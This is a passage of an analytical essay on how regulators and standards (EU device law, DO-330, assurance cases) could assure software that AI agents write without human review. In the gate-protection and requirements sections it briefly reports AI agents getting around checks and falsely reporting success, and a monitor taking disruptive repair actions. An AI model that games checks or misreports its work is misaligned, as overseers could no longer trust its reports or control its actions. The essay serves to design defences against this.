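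IntuitionLabs cites a 2025 review in which design or software-process faults accounted for 50% of recalls of devices that contain AI, compared with 22% of recalls across devices cleared by the usual US route. The figures don't show whether AI wrote any of the devices' code. Products that are mostly software will also tend to have a larger share of software faults.

The EU's AI Act likewise regulates AI systems in use. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. The main duties for high-risk systems include human oversight during operation. These duties were originally due to apply to such products from August 2027, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 August 2028.

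A calculator with a fixed formula should fall outside those duties even if an agent wrote it, because it does not infer how to produce its output. The Act's introduction could cause some argument, because it excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and an agent that fills a gap in a vague specification has arguably defined a rule. This argument would probably fail, since the legal definition depends on how the finished system works. A hospital can avoid the argument by having a pharmacist approve every dosing rule.

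### European device law and product liability

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to the calculator whether a person or an AI wrote it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. These device classes are separate from classes A to C in IEC 62304. For class IIa and above, a notified body (an organisation that a government has designated to assess devices) must examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical evidence.

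Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management, verification and validation. They generally use IEC 62304 to show this, although the Johner Institute reports that the EU has not yet harmonised the standard with the current regulation. A manufacturer that follows the standard therefore has good evidence of sound practice, but is not legally presumed to comply with the regulation.

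Every manufacturer must have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person ensures that the company properly checks its devices before release and keeps its documents up to date, but doesn't have to inspect the code. They may be an employee, so the role is not fully independent, though the manufacturer may not penalise them for doing the job properly.

AI agents also make it easier for hospital staff to write their own tools. The regulation exempts hospitals from many of a manufacturer's duties if they make a device for their own use and can justify why no equivalent product meets their patients' needs. These hospitals must still meet the basic safety requirements and document the design. A doctor who builds a dose calculator over a weekend and shares it with the ward probably hasn't met those requirements or documented the design.

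A new EU directive, which member states apply through their own laws, makes liability stricter for products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured patient must show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Contract terms cannot exclude this liability, so the disclaimers common in software licences will not protect a supplier from such claims.

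The directive gives manufacturers a good reason to keep records of how they checked AI-written code. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company does not. A manufacturer can sometimes escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not merely because none of its staff read the code.

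The directive covers death, injury, property damage and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A patient given an overdose could therefore claim under it, while a company misled by an incorrect ledger would usually have to rely on its contract or other law.

### Named clinicians in England

England's clinical safety standards also cover many record systems that device law leaves out. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use them. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

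Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable experience and training in managing risk. The organisation keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case, which explains why the system is safe enough for its intended use and gives the supporting evidence. The officer reviews and approves this work, so an identifiable registered clinician is accountable for it.

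Suppose agents rewrite the part of a record system that displays allergies. The manufacturer's officer would consider what could go wrong, such as an allergy disappearing when staff merge two records, and whether the tests cover it. The hospital's officer would then consider how the change would work at that hospital. For example, the hospital might import records from an older system that stores allergies as free text, a case the manufacturer had never tested.

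The manufacturer's officer often works for the company that built the system and may face pressure to meet its deadlines. The hospital's officer does not answer to that company, and so has much of the managerial and financial independence that ordinary code review lacks. Neither officer has to read code, and the hospital's officer depends heavily on what the manufacturer discloses. Even so, the two standards give a clinician from outside the project a chance to object before the change reaches patients.

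## What an assurance standard for unreviewed code would have to contain

Financial and health rules mostly leave suppliers to work out what evidence would justify releasing code that no person has read. Aviation has had more precise rules since 2011, at least for older kinds of tool. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires several overlapping checks on the code. Its companion, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means producing formal evidence that a tool is reliable enough to replace some of those checks. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts these standards as one way, but not the only way, to get software approved.

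### When a tool can replace a check

The evidence a team needs depends on what the tool's mistakes could do and on the software's level, which runs from A, where a failure would be most dangerous, to D. A tool that writes code can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, while a tool that checks code can only miss one that is already there. The table, based on LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, gives the tool qualification level (TQL) for each combination, with TQL-1 the most demanding.

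| Kind of tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that writes code | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checker that justifies dropping other checks too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checker that replaces only its own check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks code against the team's style rules belongs in the last row. If the team also wants to skip another review because the program found nothing wrong, the program has to meet the requirements in the middle row.

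Some aircraft makers draw a detailed model of the software and have a code generator translate it into source code. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that engineers can skip most of the usual checks on the source code if the generator is qualified. They still have to measure how long the code takes to run and confirm that the generator processed every input file. They also have to check the model itself, because qualification shows only that the code matches it. A bank with a qualified generator for its accounting rules could stop reading the code, but an accountant would still have to check the rules.

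A language model is very hard to qualify as a code generator. The team would have to list every rule by which the tool turns its input into code, check each rule, and test that the tool follows it, and nobody can write such a list for a language model. A model can also produce different code from the same specification on different days. *DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), a paper from FAS, a user group for these standards, says that even a plan for TQL-5 should cover how the team will ensure that the tool is deterministic. The team must also reassess a tool after each change, and model suppliers release updates often.

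ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. That is right if the AI's output goes unchecked. But DO-330 also allows a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. An ordinary gate gives the same verdict on the same code every time, so a team could qualify the gate and leave the agent unqualified. Pothon lists four matters to settle:

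- Coverage: the checker has to cover everything that someone would otherwise verify in the output.
- Operating conditions: the team has to run the checker with suitable settings.
- Common causes: no single error should affect both tools, which may require separate teams or different methods.
- Protection: the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checker.

Coverage is the hardest requirement to meet for financial and clinical software, because no gate can check whether an accounting rule is the right one. The gates also need checking. FAS explains that a team building a tool for TQL-1 to TQL-4 must also qualify any tool that helped build it, unless the team verifies that second tool's output. A model wrote Chen and Cheng's gate scripts, so a company would need to verify such scripts before relying on them to drop code review.

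Standards in other industries follow similar reasoning. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, a team considers whether a tool could introduce or miss a dangerous error and how likely the team is to notice. If other checks would very probably catch the error, the tool needs no qualification. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, puts tools in its strictest class if their output can end up in the running program. A coding agent would be in this class.

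In September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed applying the same principle to AI. Under the proposal, an AI tool may need no qualification if someone or something fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on unverified output in a safety-related activity, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk (EASA, 2026).

A more specific standard, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. According to BSI, its scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. The draft has an appendix on qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). One part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026. Aviation's AI standard, ED-324, was due by the end of 2026, but it concerns AI inside aircraft systems more than ordinary code written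 by an agent.

### Arguing that one change is safe

Tool qualification shows that a tool is reliable, but not that a particular change is safe. To show that, engineers write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or correct for a stated use. The safety cases that England's clinical safety officers approve are one example.

An assurance case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. A good case also lists its defeaters, which are possibilities that would make part of the argument fail if true.

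*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its main claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Testing this directly would take about 7,500 years without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule, so the case has to rest on evidence about the controls around the agent. It concludes only that such a case could be made once the company has the specified controls and the evidence meets its targets, not that the agent is safe to use now. A bank could use an unfinished case as a list of what it still has to do before a release.

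Suppose a bank's AI agents rewrite the code that spreads annual fees over twelve months. The bank might claim that the new code recognises the fees correctly and that no total error above 50,000 will reach the published accounts. The argument for this claim has four parts, all of them necessary.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is right | An accountant's answers for 30 contracts, worked out before seeing the agent's | Some contracts include installation, which follows another rule |
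| The code follows the rule | Tests against those answers, and a replay of last year's contracts | The agent changed an expected value |
| The bank released the version it checked | A comparison of the code on every server with the approved version | One server still runs old code |
| Staff would notice a remaining error | A monthly revenue check that flags differences above 50,000 | The check skips contracts with no service dates |

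Suppose the accountant looks into the installation defeater and finds that 40 of the bank's 500 contracts include installation. The bank can add a rule for those contracts, or it can narrow the claim to the other 460 and make the software reject the 40. Passing more tests of the original rule would not help.

Code that has been proved correct can still be wrong if its specification leaves out a rule. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One encoder worked for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and a function for deriving encryption keys mixed up the order of its parts, yet both passed every proof. An assurance case should therefore include a search for rules missing from the specification.

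*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to describe and manage defeaters, and cites earlier work that used language models to find them. Finding defeaters is a good job for AI because a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. As with expected values, the accountant should write their own list of defeaters before reading the model's.

### Eight requirements and how to test them

A useful standard would address failures that have already happened, many of them in the checks themselves. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a system that handles notes, scheduling and payroll for a US healthcare practice. Claude agents wrote and reviewed the code under the direction of an operator with no formal training in software. One audit stopped running without triggering a warning. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable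 backup existed. The study covers a single project and does not count defects, but its examples show what an auditor should look for.

| Requirement | Failure it answers | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Vercel's model labelled 7% of data-integrity changes low-risk | Trace a sample of low-tier changes to see whether any could alter a posting or a dose |
| Specification and expected values approved by a domain expert | Code and tests that both book a year's fee in December | Give the expert new cases, and compare the answers with the software's |
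| Gates the author cannot alter | Agents that get around a check | Use the agent's own account to try to edit, skip or fake a gate |
| Proof that every gate ran | An audit that stops without a warning | Switch off one gate and empty the folder that another scans, then see whether the release stops |
| Checkers with measured independence | An AI reviewer that misses the author's mistakes | Recalculate its miss rates from the original results |
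| Limits on harm, with rollback | Knight Capital's orders, which continued past an account limit | Exceed the limit in a test copy, then time the shutdown and the return to the old version |
| Monitoring | Knight's 97 unread warning emails | Put a wrong result into a test copy and see who notices, and when |
| A named accountable person | A serious failure with no clear owner | Run a drill in which this person has to stop a release |

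The tiers should depend on what a change could do, not on how many lines it has. The criteria for security work in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) are how much harm a mistake would do, how easily people can undo it, how little time there is to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. Ghanem would remove people from the process only if the harm is small, the action is quick to undo, the independent check is strong, and attackers have little influence. These criteria suit code changes, though time pressure is a weak reason to skip checks on a ledger, since most changes can wait a day.

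The gates need protection because agents sometimes get around them. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that a check the agent can skip is not reliable, and they let developers run the checks themselves. A bank would be safer still if the release system ran every gate automatically, under an account that neither the agent nor its developers can use.

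Chen and Cheng already reject a rebuild if any gate was skipped, and Ferris and Bonilla's study shows why a release system should do the same. The pass rate in one report from that study was based only on the checks that had returned a result. If ten of a pipeline's 100 gates stopped working and the other 90 passed, such a report would still show 100%.

For AI reviewers, Ghanem proposes a measure of independence:

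coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the author's own faults ÷ miss rate on faults from elsewhere

A ratio of 1 means the reviewer is no worse at finding the author's faults than anyone else's. If a reviewer misses 10% of planted faults but 30% of the AI author's real faults, the ratio is 3, and a test using only planted faults would have understated its miss rate on real ones by a factor of three. A bank can collect the author's real faults from earlier escapes and from faults that other gates caught. It should repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

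A reviewer that misses 60% of both kinds also has a ratio of 1, so the standard must limit the miss rate too. Ghanem's central claim is that AI systems with a common origin fail together when they build, defend and test software. He describes this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three roles, which is a reason to measure the ratio for each pair of models rather than assume it.

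Monitors need limits as well. The worst incident in Ferris and Bonilla's study began when a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work. A monitor should be allowed to raise an alarm or hold a payment, but a person should approve anything that is hard to undo.

Finally, the accountable person needs real authority. Ghanem proposes that this person own the specification, accept the remaining risk and be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. In a bank, this might be the head of financial control, who can refuse a release without the approval of the engineers' manager.

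### A report layout, a posting rule and a dose calculation

These requirements would make little difference to some changes and a great deal to others.

| | Report layout | Posting rule | Dose calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Moving a column in a monthly report | Spreading annual fees over the contract | Adding a maximum dose for patients with weak kidneys |
| Likely worst harm | A confusing page | Wrong published accounts | A patient's death |
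| Can staff undo a mistake? | Yes, within minutes | Usually, before the accounts close | Not once the patient has taken the drug |
| Who approves the expected results? | The report's owner, once | An accountant, for each rule | A pharmacist outside the project, for each rule and patient group |
| Main automated checks | Every figure matches the old report | Replay, balanced entries and a monthly revenue check | Unit types, proof of the maximum and millions of test doses |
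| Limit on harm | Return to the old layout | Hold the accounts if the monthly check fails | A separate check of each dose before anyone gives it |
| Does a person need to read the code? | No | Not always | Yes |

The layout change could ship without human review today if structural gates show that it cannot write to the ledger. Comparing the figures is still worthwhile, because a narrow column can cut off a minus sign or the last digit of a balance.

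Whether someone must read the posting code depends on the other evidence. If an accountant has supplied the expected values, the replay agrees with them, and the monthly revenue check would catch a large error in time, a programmer reading the code is unlikely to add much. If the same change can also send money out of the bank, someone should read at least that part, because neither the replay nor the revenue check is designed to find a hidden payment to a stranger.

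A function that calculates doses might have 50 lines. An independent engineer can read that in under ten minutes, so skipping the review saves almost no time. The pharmacist's work takes much longer and matters more. The hospital should have both the engineer's review and the pharmacist's work done, and run the new version alongside the old one before staff use its answers.

### Reducing checks in stages

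A company that meets these requirements still has to decide when its people can check less. Utah is trying a staged approach in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

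Even 500 prescriptions without a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.6%. That limit is reasonable for acne creams but far too high for a dose calculator.

An earlier Utah pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, counts renewals separately for each class of drug. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class, and reviewers then sample about 10%. Separate counts for each type of change would suit software too, because 250 good layout changes are very little evidence that the next posting rule is correct.

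Code calls for more caution than prescriptions do. A wrong prescription affects one patient, but a wrong dosing rule affects everyone it covers, perhaps within hours. The prescribing AI also does much the same task each time, whereas every code change is new, so a long run of good changes is evidence about the pipeline and only indirectly about the next change.

A bank could adapt the approach for one kind of posting change:

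1. An independent person checks every change before release, without seeing the AI reviewer's verdict. The bank records what each of them finds.
2. Changes that staff can easily reverse go out once they pass the gates, and the person checks them within a day.
3. The person checks a random sample, and every change that the gates or the AI reviewer found unusual.

If the checks miss a serious defect, that kind of change should return to the first stage. It should also return there when the bank adopts a new model, until the bank has measured that model's miss rates. Changes to dosing rules should stay at the first stage, because a check made a day later could come after the patient has taken the drug.

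DO-330 has a similar path for tools. Pothon explains that a team can first qualify a checker for a narrow purpose and keep a record of its use. If the record shows that another check never finds anything, the team can propose dropping that check. But a human check may find nothing because the code is good or because the reviewer has stopped looking. The bank should therefore plant faults throughout the first stage, and drop the human check only if the reviewer finds most of the planted faults and almost no real ones.

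Utah's experience also shows that people will disagree about how fast to move. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board sent a letter in April 2026 urging officials to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs in the pilot low-risk but warns that once people accept one use of AI in healthcare, they soon end up with far more of it than they planned. By then Utah had already let another company's AI renew some psychiatric drugs.

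A standard can guard against this by fixing the conditions for each stage in advance and letting permission expire. Nolla's pilot lasts twelve months under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which is expressly not a state endorsement of the company's AI. A bank could likewise let its permission to release unread posting changes lapse after a year unless the accountable person renews it based on the evidence.

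Doctronic's arrangement is a weaker model for accountability. Drug Topics (2026) reports that one of the company's physicians will remain the listed prescriber even when the AI decides independently, and that the company accepts liability. Patients therefore know whom to hold responsible, but the physician's name does not show that anyone checked the prescription.

### Cost and box-ticking

Critics can fairly object that all this takes too much work. Pothon writes that qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as the aircraft software itself. Qualifying only the gates takes less, and a team can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any documents from its supplier. But qualification applies to one tool on one system, so a hospital that buys a qualified gate would still have to qualify it on its own system.

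An automated gate saves more time than it takes to build only if the software changes often enough. If a gate takes 200 hours to build and test and saves half an hour of review per change, it takes 400 changes to recover those hours. A team that makes 900 relevant changes a month gets there in about two weeks, while a team that makes five a month needs almost seven years. A small supplier with a stable dose calculator should therefore keep having people review its changes, and build gates only where they catch errors that people miss.

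The other common objection is that companies will fill in the forms without making the software safer. This has happened with assurance cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. An official review in 2009 found the case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

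Counting checks can create the same false confidence. Ferris and Bonilla compared the healthcare system's checks with four outside security references and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%). They rightly add that this does not show that the system is secure, since a check can be documented and still fail to run.

The best protection is to have auditors try to make each safeguard fail instead of asking whether it exists. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study did this with her tests, recreating particular failures to confirm that the tests caught them. An auditor who switches off a gate and sees the release go ahead learns more than a completed form would show. Auditors should also choose the faults and the timing, because a supplier that knows the test in advance can prepare for that test alone.
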